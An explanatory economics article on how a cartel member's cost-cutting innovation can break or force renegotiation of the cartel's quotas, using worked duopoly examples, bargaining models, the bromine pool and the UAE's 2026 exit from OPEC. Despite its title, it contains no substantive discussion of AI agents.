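# How one member's cost-cutting innovation can break a cartel, and what this suggests about AI agents

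## How a cartel divides a market and what keeps members in

A cartel is an agreement among independent producers to limit output or fix prices, so that together they earn more than open competition would leave them. If one member finds a cheaper way to make the product, the profit that the group could earn goes up. Yet the cheaper process can end the agreement, as when Dow Chemical, a low-cost producer, broke with the American bromine pool in 1902. ("Pool" is the nineteenth-century American word for a cartel that shares output, sales or revenue.)

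Most cartels are illegal in most countries today. Before the Second World War many were legal, and governments helped to set some of them up. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a survey of the empirical studies, puts the average cartel's life at about five years, but many collapse within their first year and a few last for decades. Members of every cartel are tempted to cheat, so that temptation alone cannot explain why some cartels last so much longer than others.

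### Quotas, payments and monitoring

The members first have to agree on a quota for each member, which is the output or market share it is allowed. Some cartels instead split the market by territory or customer, and bidding rings take turns submitting the winning bid. Under each arrangement, every member gives up sales it could have made. Members bargain over quotas based on the plants and costs they have when they sign, and Levenstein and Suslow, in their reference entry *cartels*, list later changes in firms' costs among the things that make this bargaining difficult.

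Because the cartel price is well above the cost of making one more unit, every member would like to sell more than its quota, so the members monitor one another. Between 1991 and 1995, citric acid producers shared monthly sales figures and reviewed them at the end of each year. A company that had exceeded its quota had to buy acid the following year from one that had fallen short. Harrington (2006), in *How Do Cartels Operate?*, found similar buy-backs in a review of about 20 European Commission decisions, and found that members monitored sales more closely than prices. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Collusion under monitoring of sales*, give a theoretical reason for the buy-backs. In a class of models where firms can see their rivals' sales but not their prices, punishing all members equally cannot sustain any collusion, but requiring members above quota to compensate those below it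 can.

Such compensation is one kind of side payment, which is money or another benefit that one member gives another to keep it in the agreement. In Japanese construction, the firm that won a rigged bid paid "cooperation money" to the losers. A member can also compensate another by conceding business in another market where the same firms compete.

The surest way for a cartel to monitor its members is to take selling out of their hands. In a joint sales agency, one office sells every member's output, so no member can secretly cut its price. Seven of the nineteen industries in Levenstein and Suslow's set of case studies had one, and most of those seven were among the more successful cartels. According to *Vertical Restraints in the Bromine Cartel*, the American bromine producers came close to this arrangement from 1885, pooling their output and selling only to two distributors. When demand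 was weak, the distributors kept the price up by letting stocks accumulate. The stocks also served as a threat, because the distributors could dump them on the market if anyone cheated or tried to enter.

### Why staying has to pay

Cartel members usually cannot sue a partner who breaks their agreement, as firms can with an ordinary contract. In *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, Levenstein (1996) points out that American courts would not enforce many of these contracts before 1890, and that the contracts were illegal after that year. Between the wars, members of international cartels outside the United States could meet openly and fine one another, but they generally assumed that no third party would enforce their agreements. Austria was one exception, allowing cartels with legally binding contracts until it joined the European Union in 1995. In *Registered cartels in Austria*, Fink,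 Schmidt-Dengler and colleagues (2017) examined the archived agreements and found that even with binding contracts, the quota cartels set up regular reporting and compensation for departures from quota.

Without a court, the agreement has to be worth more to each member than breaking it, and worth more again in every later period. The standard way to make this exact is a small model, which Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, use as their base case. (They wrote about firms that coordinate without talking, but the arithmetic is the same for a signed cartel.)

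Two firms make the same product at the same cost. At the cartel price they earn a joint profit π each period and split it equally. How much a firm cares about later periods is its discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1: one euro next period is worth δ euros now. A firm that keeps the agreement for ever earns

π/2 + δπ/2 + δ²π/2 + … = (π/2)/(1−δ).

A firm that cheats shaves its price slightly, takes every customer, and earns practically the whole of π, once. From then on its rival competes. With identical products and equal costs, competition pushes the price down to cost, and both firms earn nothing. So the agreement holds if

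(π/2)/(1−δ) ≥ π, which is the same as δ ≥ 1/2.

One half is the critical discount factor, δ*, the lowest value of δ at which every member prefers keeping the agreement to cheating on it. With π = 100 and δ = 0.9, staying is worth 500 and cheating is worth 100. With δ = 0.4, staying is worth only about 83, so the firm cheats.

This test is easy to pass if δ reflects only the interest rate, since one half corresponds to interest of 100% per period. It is harder if a cheat can keep its lower price for several periods before anyone responds. The discount factor over that whole time must then reach one half, which is why cartels spend so much effort on getting prompt sales figures. More members also make the test harder. With n equal firms the threshold is 1 − 1/n, so three firms need 2/3 and ten need 0.9, because each gets a smaller share for staying and would still capture the whole market by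 cheating. Unequal shares have a similar effect. If two firms have equal costs but one has only 30% of the market, that firm needs a discount factor of 0.7. Some firms are also impatient. Levenstein thinks that bromine producers managed to collude where many mass producers of the period failed partly because the bromine producers carried less debt and could afford to wait.

The cheat's future profits are zero because a breach sets off a price war, meaning a return to competition or to prices below the competitive level. Ivaldi and colleagues say this threat works only if the loss is large enough to deter cheating and the other members find it in their own interest to carry out the price war once somebody has cheated. Both conditions are easily met in the base case, where the firms are equally strong.

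Economists have long disagreed about what a price war means for a cartel. In 1964, George Stigler took it as a sign of collapse. Twenty years later, Edward Green and Robert Porter answered that it could be part of how a cartel normally works. In their model, members see the price fall but cannot tell whether someone cheated or demand dropped. They have to retaliate in either case, because otherwise any member could cheat and blame the lower price on weak demand.

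Levenstein tested these ideas against the letters and contracts of the bromine producers from 1885 to 1914, a period with six price wars. Some of the wars fit Green and Porter fairly well. In 1888 the German producers believed that American firms were shipping to Europe, and the war that followed lasted 12 weeks and lowered the price by about 4%. Others were open disputes over members' shares. In 1891 an agreement ran out, the members could not settle the terms of a new pool, and prices fell by 39% during an 82-week war. She concludes that nineteenth-century price wars came more often from bargaining or coordination trouble than from doubts about cheating. This matters for innovation because a member with a cheaper process has something to bargain about even if nobody has cheated.

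### Who changes, and what happens next

A process innovation is a new method that lowers the cost of making the same product. How much it disturbs a cartel depends on how far it lowers that cost. An innovation is called drastic if it cuts the cost so much that the innovator can charge its full monopoly price and rivals still cannot sell at a profit. Suppose that buyers take 100 − p units at a price of p, and that every firm's cost is 60 per unit until one member lowers its own. If that member's cost falls to 40, its monopoly price is 70, but in open competition rivals would undercut any price above 60, so it has to charge just below 60. If its cost falls to 10, its monopoly price is 55, which rivals cannot match without a loss. In this example, the innovation is drastic if the new cost is below 20.

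Whether the innovator belongs to the cartel matters a good deal. A member accepted its quota under its old costs, and after innovating it can ask for better terms, cheat or leave. A firm that never joined isn't bound by a quota, so the cartel faces a new entrant, which it can fight, invite in or give up sales to. Histories that don't separate the two cases tend to credit "new technology" with breaking agreements that the technology's owner had never signed.

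Ivaldi and colleagues add to their base case a probability ρ that a drastic innovation arrives in a given period and wipes out any firm without it. This raises the critical discount factor from 1/2 to 1/(2(1−ρ)), whether the innovator is one of the two members or an outsider. At ρ = 0.2 it is 0.625, and once ρ exceeds one half, collusion cannot be sustained however patient the members are. A member is equally likely to innovate whether or not it cheats, so the possibility of innovation affects its choice only by shortening the time it can expect to share the cartel's profit. The result explains why firms cheat early when they expect the cartel to end, but not whether a member that has already innovated would rather leave or renegotiate, because the model assumes that the innovator takes the market.

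A member can also add capacity without any innovation, by building more of the same plant at the same cost per unit, and then want a quota to match. This strains an agreement for reasons similar to those for a cost cut. The larger firm gains more by undercutting and has less to fear from smaller rivals. For two firms, Ivaldi and colleagues give a threshold of 1/(1+λ), where λ is the smaller firm's capacity divided by the larger one's, provided that the smaller firm could not serve the whole market alone. The threshold is 1/2 for equal firms and 2/3 if one has twice the capacity of the other. But the opening puzzle does not arise here, since extra plant that stands idle does not raise the group's profit.

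The United Arab Emirates' departure from OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, on 1 May 2026 is a capacity case. The state oil company's spending had raised capacity by nearly 40% in six years, to 4.85 million barrels a day, against a quota of 3.4 million, according to The National's *No more quotas* (2026). An analyst whom Ziady, Salem and Tamimi (2026), in *UAE quits OPEC in blow to cartel that could reshape global oil*, quote puts the quota at 3.2 million. Either way about a third of the capacity had no quota to go with it. (Levenstein and Suslow leave OPEC out of their survey altogether, on the ground that governments have aims besides profit, so it is an imperfect guide to private cartels.)

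After a member innovates, the agreement may break down and the members may go back to competing. They may instead keep the cartel going by rewriting the quotas to give the innovator a bigger share. Or the innovator may take over the industry by driving the other members out or buying them, which would end the cartel.

A price war can come before any of these. Levenstein describes how a member whose costs have secretly fallen might start one deliberately to show the others that its costs are low, since only a low-cost firm could sustain such prices for long. The others would then cut their output to make room for it. An observer during the war would probably report that the cartel had collapsed. The way cartels are counted can also obscure a renegotiation. In one well-known data set, Valerie Suslow counts a new cartel whenever the members restructured the contract after a key member left or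 to bring in an important new one. That rule is defensible, but it can record a successful renegotiation as the end of one cartel and the start of another.

### When to blame the innovation

There is a good case that an innovation caused a cartel's breakdown if the innovation came first, the innovator itself complained about its terms or left the cartel, and no other cause explains the timing as well.

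An innovation that comes before a cartel's collapse did not necessarily cause it. Levenstein and Suslow note that technology changed in the oil industry during the life of a cartel that dates from 1871, and that the change did not disrupt collusion. Knowing that a discontented member ended a cartel is also not enough to infer an innovation. *The Discontent Cartel Member and Cartel Collapse* (Harrington, Hüschelrath and colleagues, 2014) traces the end of the German cement cartel of 1991–2002 to Readymix, a producer that wanted to grow beyond the share the cartel had fixed for it and undercut the others. That explanation does not require a new production process.

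The condition about timing is the hardest to meet, as the UAE's exit from OPEC shows. The extra capacity came first, and the country had complained about its quota for years. Its own statement, reported in *UAE quits OPEC in shock move amid energy turmoil* (Connor, 2026), cites its "current and future capacity". But it left two months into the Iran war, with the Strait of Hormuz largely shut and its output in March down by 45%. The energy minister said that the decision followed a look at the situation in the strait, and that leaving at that moment would spare other producers pressure on prices. An analyst at Chatham House, the London policy institute, told The National that the exit was more about "timing than intent". So the extra capacity explains why the UAE wanted to leave, but the war better explains why it left in the spring of 2026. In September it pumped 3.9 million barrels a day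 on OPEC's figures, 470,000 more than its quota would have allowed, according to MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026). That is consistent with the quota having been too tight, but it doesn't show whether capacity or the war determined when the UAE left.

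## Why a fixed quota fails after one member's costs fall, and why it is hard to rewrite

A member's exit payoff is what it would earn if it left and the agreement ended. A fixed quota has become too tight when the exit payoff exceeds the member's profit under the quota. When the member's costs fall, both amounts rise, but the exit payoff rises faster. The example below uses made-up numbers to show how much faster.

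### When the old quota stops paying

Two firms make the same product. The price is 100 minus the total number of units they sell, and each unit costs either firm 40 to make. They form a cartel with a quota of 15 units each. The price is then 70, so each firm makes 30 on every unit and earns 450 per period. A single owner of both firms would choose the same total output, so the two firms cannot earn more combined.

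If the agreement ended, the firms would compete, and a good deal depends on how. In Cournot competition, which takes its name from the nineteenth-century French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, each firm decides how much to produce while taking the other's output as given, and the price adjusts until buyers take the total. Outputs settle where neither firm would gain by changing its own. A firm with cost c whose rival has cost r then produces

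(100 − 2c + r)/3

units, and its profit is the square of that number. With both costs at 40, each firm produces 20 units, the price is 60, and each earns 400. So the cartel is worth 50 per period to each member. A cheat could sell 22.5 units while its partner kept to 15, and would earn about 506 once before competition began. That makes the critical discount factor 0.53.

Suppose Firm 1 finds a process that lowers its cost to 20. It earns 50 on each of the 15 units in its old quota, or 750. In open competition it would produce about 33 units to Firm 2's 13, at a price of about 53, and earn about 1,111. Firm 1 leaves the cartel, however patient it is, because competition is no longer a punishment for it. Firm 2's profit drops from 450 to about 178, even though it has changed nothing.

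A much smaller cut would have been enough. Under the quota, Firm 1 sells 15 units, so each cut of 1 in its unit cost raises its profit by 15. In open competition, the same cut would raise its profit by about 27 at first, because Firm 1 would sell 20 units and also take sales from Firm 2. Firm 1's initial gain of 50 from being in the cartel rather than competing disappears once its unit cost falls below 36.25, a cut of about 9%. Cheating becomes more tempting well before that point. At a cost of 38, Firm 1's critical discount factor is already 0.74.

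Firm 1's cost must fall further before it gains by leaving if the firms would then compete on price, which economists call Bertrand competition. With equal costs, both would earn nothing outside the cartel, as in Ivaldi and colleagues' base case, so each gains the full 450 from the cartel. After innovating, Firm 1 could charge just under 40, Firm 2's cost, and sell 60 units. Its profit from leaving would rise by 60 for every 1 that its cost fell, and would exceed its quota profit once its cost fell below 30. At a cost of 20, Firm 1 would earn 1,200 by leaving and Firm 2 would earn nothing.

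The innovation is not drastic in either case, because even if Firm 1 could produce at zero cost, its monopoly price would be 50, and Firm 2 could profitably undercut that. So an innovator can want to leave a cartel long before it is strong enough to ignore its rival. It does need some room to expand output, but even if Firm 1 could make no more than 20 units at its new cost, it would earn 800 in Cournot competition, compared with 750 on the old quota.

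In the Cournot case, Firm 2 cannot profitably pay Firm 1 enough to accept the old quotas. Firm 1 would want at least 361 per period to stay, but the old quotas are worth only 272 to Firm 2. Together, the firms earn 1,200 under the old quotas and about 1,289 in open competition, because the quotas keep half the output in the plant with twice the cost. To save the cartel, the firms have to shift production to Firm 1 as well as transfer money.

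### The room for a new deal

A better agreement exists. In Cournot competition, each firm already produces the output that maximizes its profit given the other's output, so cutting that output slightly loses it almost no profit. A slight cut by the other firm raises the price and increases its profit by more. If both cut a little, both are better off, however unequal their costs. Escrihuela Villar's *Partial collusion in an asymmetric duopoly* similarly finds that firms in a repeated Cournot duopoly can always sustain at least some collusion if they are patient enough, whatever the gap in costs, but that the less efficient firm limits how far they can collude.

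Suppose the members in the example set new quotas of 27 for Firm 1 and 9 for Firm 2. At the resulting price of 64, Firm 1 earns 1,188 and Firm 2 earns 216. Both earn more than their exit payoffs, and neither would gain by cheating if its discount factor is at least 0.6. Firm 2 could bargain for more, but any quota deal that leaves Firm 1 at least its exit payoff of 1,111 gives Firm 2 at most about 258. Under any quota deal both would accept, Firm 2 would therefore earn between about 178, its exit payoff, and about 258, far below the 450 it used to earn. Firm 2 could get slightly more, up to 275, if the firms divided the customers instead of the output and each charged its most profitable price in its own territory.

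Side payments make a much bigger difference because they allow Firm 2 to stop producing altogether. Firm 1 then makes 40 units, sells them at 60 and earns 1,600, which is more than the two firms could earn together under any division of production. Firm 1 could pay Firm 2 the full 450 and keep 1,150, still 39 more than it would earn in open competition.

| After the innovation (Cournot competition if the agreement ends) | Price | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns | Together |
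|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old quotas, 15 and 15 | 70 | 750 | 450 | 1,200 |
| Open competition | 53 | 1,111 | 178 | 1,289 |
| New quotas, 27 and 9 | 64 | 1,188 | 216 | 1,404 |
| Firm 1 produces alone and pays Firm 2 450 | 60 | 1,150 | 450 | 1,600 |

Innovation explains why a cartel's old terms end, but a full explanation of why the cartel itself ends must also include why the members failed to agree on new terms. Dow, for example, left the bromine pool although a larger quota was available to it.

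### How the members might split the gain

Economists often predict the terms of a deal with the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal. If the sides can pay each other, each gets its exit payoff plus half of what the agreement adds. In the example the agreement adds 311, so Firm 1 would end up with about 1,267 and Firm 2 with about 333. Without payments, the Nash solution is very close to the quotas of 27 and 9. Either way, Firm 2 gets much less than its old 450, because the old agreement does not affect the result once it is no longer an alternative.

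*Incentives for Process Innovation in a Collusive Duopoly* (Engel 2007) builds this into a model of innovation. Two firms with the same costs first decide whether to invest in a cheaper process, and then collude when they sell. They divide the cartel's profit by Nash bargaining, and if bargaining fails, they compete on price. With the example's numbers, each firm earns 450 if neither innovates. If only Firm 1 innovates, it earns 1,400 and Firm 2 earns 200. If both innovate, each earns 800. When the innovation is drastic ("radical" in Engel's terms), the innovator has no reason to collude, because the other firm cannot undercut it.

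Engel's main finding is that firms have less incentive to innovate when they collude than when they compete. In the example, Firm 1 would spend up to 1,200 on the new process if it expected to compete afterwards, but only up to 950 if it expected to collude, because innovating means giving up its half of the old cartel profit. But collusion also adds a motive to innovate that competition lacks, since a firm that fails to innovate loses part of its share to a partner that does. If the process costs 500 to develop, each firm is better off investing whether or not the other does, so both invest and each ends up with 300 instead of 450. A cartel member may therefore innovate partly to keep its own quota from shrinking.

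In this model the cartel survives every innovation that is not drastic, largely because Engel assumes that each firm can enforce both the agreement and the side payments against the other. Few cartels outside a place like pre-1995 Austria could do that. Members also may not choose the Nash split. In *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), algorithms playing a Cournot duopoly with unequal firms came closest to a different rule, the "equal relative gains" solution.

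### Which price, and how to pay

Even members who agree that the innovator deserves more will disagree about the price, because a firm's preferred price rises with its cost. Firm 1 would now like 60, while Firm 2 would still like 70. If they kept equal shares and cut the price to 60, Firm 1's profit would rise from 750 to 800 and Firm 2's would fall from 450 to 400. The cut would shift 50 from Firm 2 to Firm 1 without raising their combined profit, and Firm 1 would still earn far less than its exit payoff.

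*Profit-Sharing vs Price-Fixing Collusion with Heterogeneous Firms* (Hattori, 2021) compares two ways that firms with unequal costs can collude. In profit-sharing, the low-cost firm serves the whole market at its own preferred price and pays the other to stay out. In price-fixing, the firms bargain over a common price, split the sales equally and pay each other nothing. If they don't reach an agreement in either case, they compete on price. Profit-sharing earns more in total, but the high-cost firm tends to prefer price-fixing. For example, if a smaller innovation lowers Firm 1's cost from 40 to 36, Firm 1 would receive 632 and Firm 2 would receive 392 under profit-sharing, compared with about 510 and 450 under price-fixing.

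Hattori assumes that the market is large enough, relative to the gap in costs, for both firms to gain from either kind of agreement. In the example, this holds only while Firm 1's cost stays above 30. Below that level, Firm 1 also earns more from price competition than from its old quota. The firms can then no longer compromise by fixing prices and selling equal amounts, and Firm 2 has to accept payment for giving up business.

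Competition law generally prohibits such payments, and they require more contracting than a common price does, so the authorities are more likely to notice them. Some cartels have found less visible methods. Hattori cites work by Clark and Houde on Canadian gasoline cartels, in which the stations with the lowest costs raised their prices last. The extra customers they gained during the delay amounted to a payment from the other stations, though no money changed hands.

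The payments also have to be self-enforcing. If Firm 1 pays Firm 2 its 450 at the end of each period, it will be tempted to sell its 40 units, keep the whole 1,600 and let the agreement collapse. It will keep paying only if its discount factor is about 0.92 or higher. A smaller payment lowers this threshold, to 0.68 at the Nash figure of 333. Paying in advance works better still, because Firm 2 starts producing at once if the money doesn't arrive, so Firm 1 gains nothing by withholding it. Firm 2 could then take the 450 and produce anyway, but this would earn it only another 100, and a discount factor of about 0.27 is enough to deter it. Hattori finds the same shift in a price-setting model, where paying first removes the low-cost firm's temptation to cheat and increases the high-cost firm's.

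Unequal patience can also rule out payments. When both firms have the same discount factor, Hattori finds profit-sharing easier to sustain than price-fixing. When the low-cost firm is more patient, price-fixing may be the only form of collusion that lasts. Hattori thinks efficient firms probably tend to be more patient, which would make profit-sharing rare among unequal firms even if nobody were investigating them.

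### What the other members cannot see

So far Firm 2 has known Firm 1's exact costs. In practice, it usually sees a demand for a larger quota and a claim about a new process. Engel remarks that process innovation is relatively easy to hide while it is under way, so an innovator has a realistic chance of surprising its competitor. This secrecy also makes it hard for an innovator to prove its claim, and it lets a member with no innovation easily make the same claim.

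Suppose Firm 1 says its cost is 20 and asks for the quotas of 27 and 9. If the claim is true and Firm 2 refuses, Firm 1 leaves and Firm 2 earns 178 instead of 216, a loss of 38 per period. But Firm 1's cost may have fallen only to 38. In that case, if Firm 1 is patient enough, it would keep to its old quota after a refusal, and Firm 2 would keep earning 450. Accepting the new quotas would then reduce Firm 2's profit to 216, a loss of 234 per period. If these are the only two possibilities, Firm 2 should refuse unless it is at least 86% sure that the claim is true. A sensible Firm 2 will therefore sometimes refuse a real innovator and lose the cartel, even though both firms would have preferred a deal.

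A cartel could try to solve this by designing the agreement so that members report their costs honestly, but how well that works depends on how long a cost advantage lasts. *Optimal Collusion with Private Information* (Athey and Bagwell, 2001) studies firms whose costs change at random each period and are hidden from one another. In the most profitable schemes, the low-cost firm serves the market, and firms that report high costs give up sales now in exchange for a larger expected share later. A firm has little reason to lie, because taking a larger share today means getting a smaller one later.

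Their later paper, *Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks* (Athey and Bagwell, 2004), shows how this breaks down when costs persist. It names process innovations as one reason firms' costs are private. In a simple rotation, a firm that reports low costs gets a large share in odd periods and a reduced one in even periods. The reduced share discourages firms from falsely reporting low costs. If costs are drawn afresh each period, little is lost in the even periods. But if a firm's low costs persist, the rotation wastes its innovation by shifting sales to its high-cost partner every second period.

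In the extreme case where costs never change, Athey and Bagwell find that the most profitable scheme ignores costs, provided the firms are patient enough and the possible costs follow any of a broad family of distributions. Every firm charges the highest price that buyers will pay, and the firms split the market equally. They could instead begin with a period of low prices, in which efficient firms prove that their costs are low, and then divide the market according to cost. Levenstein's idea that a member might start a price war to reveal its low costs is one such scheme. For these distributions, though, the lost profit outweighs the later gain in efficiency. *Collusion and Price Rigidity* (Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico, 2004) arrives at the same rigid arrangement by assuming instead that costs vary from period to period and that every punishment has to fall on all the firms equally.

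This puts fixed quotas in a better light. They look like carelessness once somebody has innovated, but they also spare the members a constant stream of claims that none of them can check. The trouble is that Athey and Bagwell's result is about the best plan at the outset, before the firms know how far apart their costs will be, and it needs every firm to be patient enough to stick to it. They note themselves that persistent costs make collusion harder to support, partly because the firms can end up so unequal. In the example, equal shares stop working once Firm 1's cost falls below 36.25. The rigidity that protects a cartel against false claims leaves it exposed to a true one. (The 2004 model assumes that buyers take the same quantity at any price up to their limit. Athey and Bagwell's supplement to the published paper (2008) takes up downward-sloping demand and Cournot competition, which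 are closer to the example here.)

Private information about costs is a bigger problem for larger cartels. Cramton and Palfrey (1990), in *Cartel Enforcement with Uncertainty About Costs*, show that a large cartel cannot reach the monopoly outcome when each firm alone knows its costs and a defection leads to open competition. They also show that the cartel can overcome this problem by letting the agreement take effect without unanimous approval. If this also holds for changing quotas, a cartel that lets a majority rewrite the shares would cope better with an innovator than one that gives every member a veto.

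### When the innovation is still to come

A further obstacle would remain even if everyone knew everyone's costs. Powell (2006) describes it for states in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is always some peaceful division that both would prefer. Powell argues that they sometimes fight anyway because a party whose power is growing cannot bind itself to today's terms. It may promise to be generous later, but once it is stronger it will want to renegotiate, and its opponent knows this.

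Suppose two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every period. Each has an even chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything from then on, and war destroys a fifth of the value. With a discount factor of 0.9, fighting now is worth 4 to State 2. Next period, State 1's chance of winning will rise permanently to 90%. State 1 will then demand at least 0.72 per period, because that is what it could expect from fighting, and State 2 will get at most 0.28. Even if State 1 hands over the whole benefit today, State 2 can expect at most 3.52 by waiting, so State 2 attacks now. If State 1's chance were going to rise only to 80%, waiting could be worth as much as 4.24 to State 2, and the two could reach a deal.

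Powell's general condition for a breakdown is

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

Here B is the total value of all present and future benefits, and M₁ and M₂ are what the two sides could secure by force, starting from period t or t+1. The left-hand side measures how fast power is shifting towards side 1. The right-hand side is the surplus the two sides save by not fighting. Bargaining fails when the shift is larger than the surplus.

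If Firm 1's new process is already running and nothing more will change, this mechanism cannot cause a breakdown, because the left side of the condition is negative and the surplus is still positive. In Powell's simplest case, with one round and no expected shift, the party with the stronger claim asks for more, and the other would rather concede than fight, however large the concession. A breakdown after a completed innovation therefore needs one of the other explanations, such as secret costs or payments that the members cannot safely make.

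Powell's argument that an expected jump is more dangerous, because it gives the weakening side a reason to act first, applies less directly to cartels than it seems to. War in the model settles the division permanently, at today's odds, but a price war between two firms usually doesn't. If Firm 2 breaks the agreement now, it earns 400 this period, and the new process still arrives in the next. After that it earns 178, exactly as if it had waited. For Powell's logic to apply, Firm 2 would need a way to turn today's equality into a lasting advantage, for instance by signing up customers for many years or driving Firm 1 out of business before the new plant opens.

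Without such a way, Firm 2's decision depends on whether it expects a new deal. If it cheats in the last period before the innovation, it gains about 56. If it stays and the members then agree on quotas of 27 and 9, it will earn 38 more in every later period than it would in open competition, which is worth about 344 today at a discount factor of 0.9. It therefore stays if it expects that agreement, and cheats if it thinks the members will never agree on new quotas. This means a cartel can end before the innovation arrives, because the firm that is about to fall behind cheats. The timing gives a rough way to tell whether a historical cartel was disrupted by an expected fall in costs or by one that had already happened. If the other members cheated before the new process was in use, that suggests they expected the fall, and if the innovator made demands or left afterwards, that suggests its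 costs had already fallen.

Powell is cautious about how often power shifts enough to matter. In a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, he notes that the condition seems to require a very large shift, and that a side that sees one coming can often offset part of it by spending more on arms. A cartel member can similarly invest in its own cheaper process, as both firms do in Engel's model. Powell adds that a deal is easier when the rising side can credibly hand over more, for example because it has access to capital markets. A firm about to innovate could borrow against its future profits and compensate the others in advance.

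Another of Powell's cases fits the resistance to permanent quota cuts rather well. Sometimes two sides bargain over something that is itself a source of power, as the Golan Heights were in 1967, so each concession weakens the side that makes it and invites further demands. Powell takes up a model by James Fearon in which gradual concessions do not lead to war. A sudden loss of strength can, though the loss has to be fairly large if war destroys a fixed share of the benefits.

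For Firm 2, a quota of 9 instead of 15 is closer to a gradual concession, because it could probably keep its plant in working order and expand again if Firm 1 broke its word. Accepting money to stop producing is a much bigger step. Once Firm 2 has scrapped its plant and lost its customers, its exit payoff is close to zero, and Firm 1 has no reason to keep paying 450 each period. Firm 2 would do better to ask for the whole sum at once. At a discount factor of 0.9, 450 in every period is worth 4,500 today, and Firm 1 could pay that and still earn more than it would under open competition. But Firm 1 would then have bought Firm 2 out, and the two would no longer be a cartel.

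## How a cost lead weakens the threat of a price war

An innovator may cheat on a cartel even when it earns more inside the cartel than it would outside. The threat of a price war normally stops members from cheating, but a member with lower costs than its rivals still makes money during a price war. Ivaldi and colleagues calculate how much this weakens the threat by giving the two firms in their base case different costs.

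### What the innovator keeps in a price war

The two firms sell to buyers who will buy a fixed total quantity, D, at any price up to r. One firm's unit cost is cL and the other's is cH, which is higher. Despite their different costs, both firms want to charge r, because a lower price would not increase total sales. They split the market equally.

If either firm cheats, competition pushes the price down to just under cH. The high-cost firm then earns nothing, as in the base case, so its critical discount factor is still 1/2. The low-cost firm serves every buyer and keeps cH − cL on each unit. It prefers the agreement to cheating if

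(r − cL)(D/2)/(1−δ) ≥ (r − cL)D + δ(cH − cL)D/(1−δ).

The left side is half the market at the cartel price for ever. The right side is the whole market at that price for one period, followed by the profit from the price war. Let γ stand for 2(cH − cL)/(r − cL), which is the low-cost firm's profit in a price war divided by its profit in the cartel. The condition then simplifies to

δ ≥ 1/(2 − γ).

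Suppose that buyers want 100 units and will pay up to 10, and that both firms' costs are 6. Each earns 200 per period in the cartel. A firm that cheats gains an extra 200 once, then loses 200 in every period of the price war that follows. Now suppose one member's cost falls to 4. Its cartel profit rises to 300, so cheating brings an extra 300. But it loses only 100 per period in the price war, because it still earns 200 by selling at just under 6. The larger gain and smaller punishment raise its critical discount factor from 0.50 to 0.75.

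If the innovator's cost falls to 2, γ reaches 1 and the innovator earns as much in a price war as in the cartel. Below 2, it prefers the price war to equal shares, so it will leave the cartel however patient it is. Competition authorities call a firm that won't go along with its rivals' pricing a "maverick", and Ivaldi and colleagues suggest that such a firm may simply have very different costs.

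A critical discount factor of 0.75 is still easy to reach if the members catch cheats quickly. A firm that values next month's profit at 98% of this month's would comfortably exceed it if its partner responded within a month. With equal costs, the threat of a price war would deter this firm even if it could cheat for about 34 months before anyone noticed. With a cost of 4, that limit drops to about 14 months, and with a cost of 3, to less than seven. A cartel with an innovator in it therefore needs sales figures that reveal cheating sooner.

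Assuming that buyers take a fixed quantity makes the cartel look more stable than it is. In the earlier example of price competition, buyers took 30 units at the cartel price of 70 and 60 units in a price war, and Firm 1 preferred the war once its cost had fallen from 40 to below 30. If buyers had taken 30 units at any price up to 70, Firm 1 would have preferred the war only once its cost had fallen below 10.

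Larger cartels are also more fragile than the two-firm model suggests. With five equal members, each has a fifth of the sales, but a lone innovator would still take the whole market in a price war. If all five start with a cost of 6 and buyers pay up to 10, a member that alone cuts its cost below 5 would earn more from a price war than from the cartel.

### Giving the innovator a larger share

The members can restore some of the threat's force by giving the innovator more of the market. With a larger share, it has more to lose in a price war and fewer of its partner's customers left to take. If its share is α, it keeps the agreement as long as

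α ≥ 1 − δ(1 − γ/2).

The high-cost firm gets the remaining 1 − α of the market but could capture all of it once by cheating, so it keeps the agreement only if α ≤ δ. Collusion is therefore easiest when α = δ, the largest share the innovator can have before its partner cheats. At that share, the critical discount factor is 1/(2 − γ/2).

| Innovator's cost (partner's cost 6, buyers pay up to 10) | γ | Innovator earns in the cartel, equal shares | Innovator earns in a price war | δ*, equal shares | δ*, adjusted shares |
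|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 250 | 100 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 300 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 400 | 400 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Giving the innovator a larger share of the market only partly solves the problem, because the same split must keep both firms from cheating. If δ is 0.7 and the innovator's cost is 4, any share for the innovator between 53% and 70% will hold. At a cost of 2, only shares between 65% and 70% will. If δ is 0.55, no split will hold even at a cost of 4, because the innovator would need at least 63% of the market and its partner at least 45%.

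Adjusted shares can keep the cartel together after equal shares have failed. If the innovator's cost falls to zero, it earns 600 in a price war and only 500 from half the market, but the cartel can still hold at a δ of about 0.71 if the innovator gets 71% of the sales. No cost cut in this model can be drastic, because the monopoly price stays at 10 and a partner with a cost of 6 can always undercut that. Members who are patient enough can therefore always find a split that holds, provided that they know each other's costs and can agree on one.

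### When the members only expect an innovation

The prospect of an innovation can weaken a cartel before anyone innovates. If a drastic innovation arrives with probability ρ each period, the cartel survives each period with probability 1 − ρ. One euro of next period's cartel profit is then worth only δ(1−ρ) euros today, where δ is the discount factor. This product, rather than δ alone as in the base case, has to be at least 1/2 for the cartel to hold, which gives the threshold for δ of 1/(2(1−ρ)) in Ivaldi and colleagues.

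The threshold is 0.56 when ρ is 0.1, 0.67 when ρ is 0.25, and 1 when ρ is 0.5. These figures depend heavily on the length of a period, which is the time members take to respond to cheating. If they take a year, a 50% chance of innovation each year rules out collusion. If they take a month, the same yearly chance is less than 6% per period, and the threshold is only 0.53.

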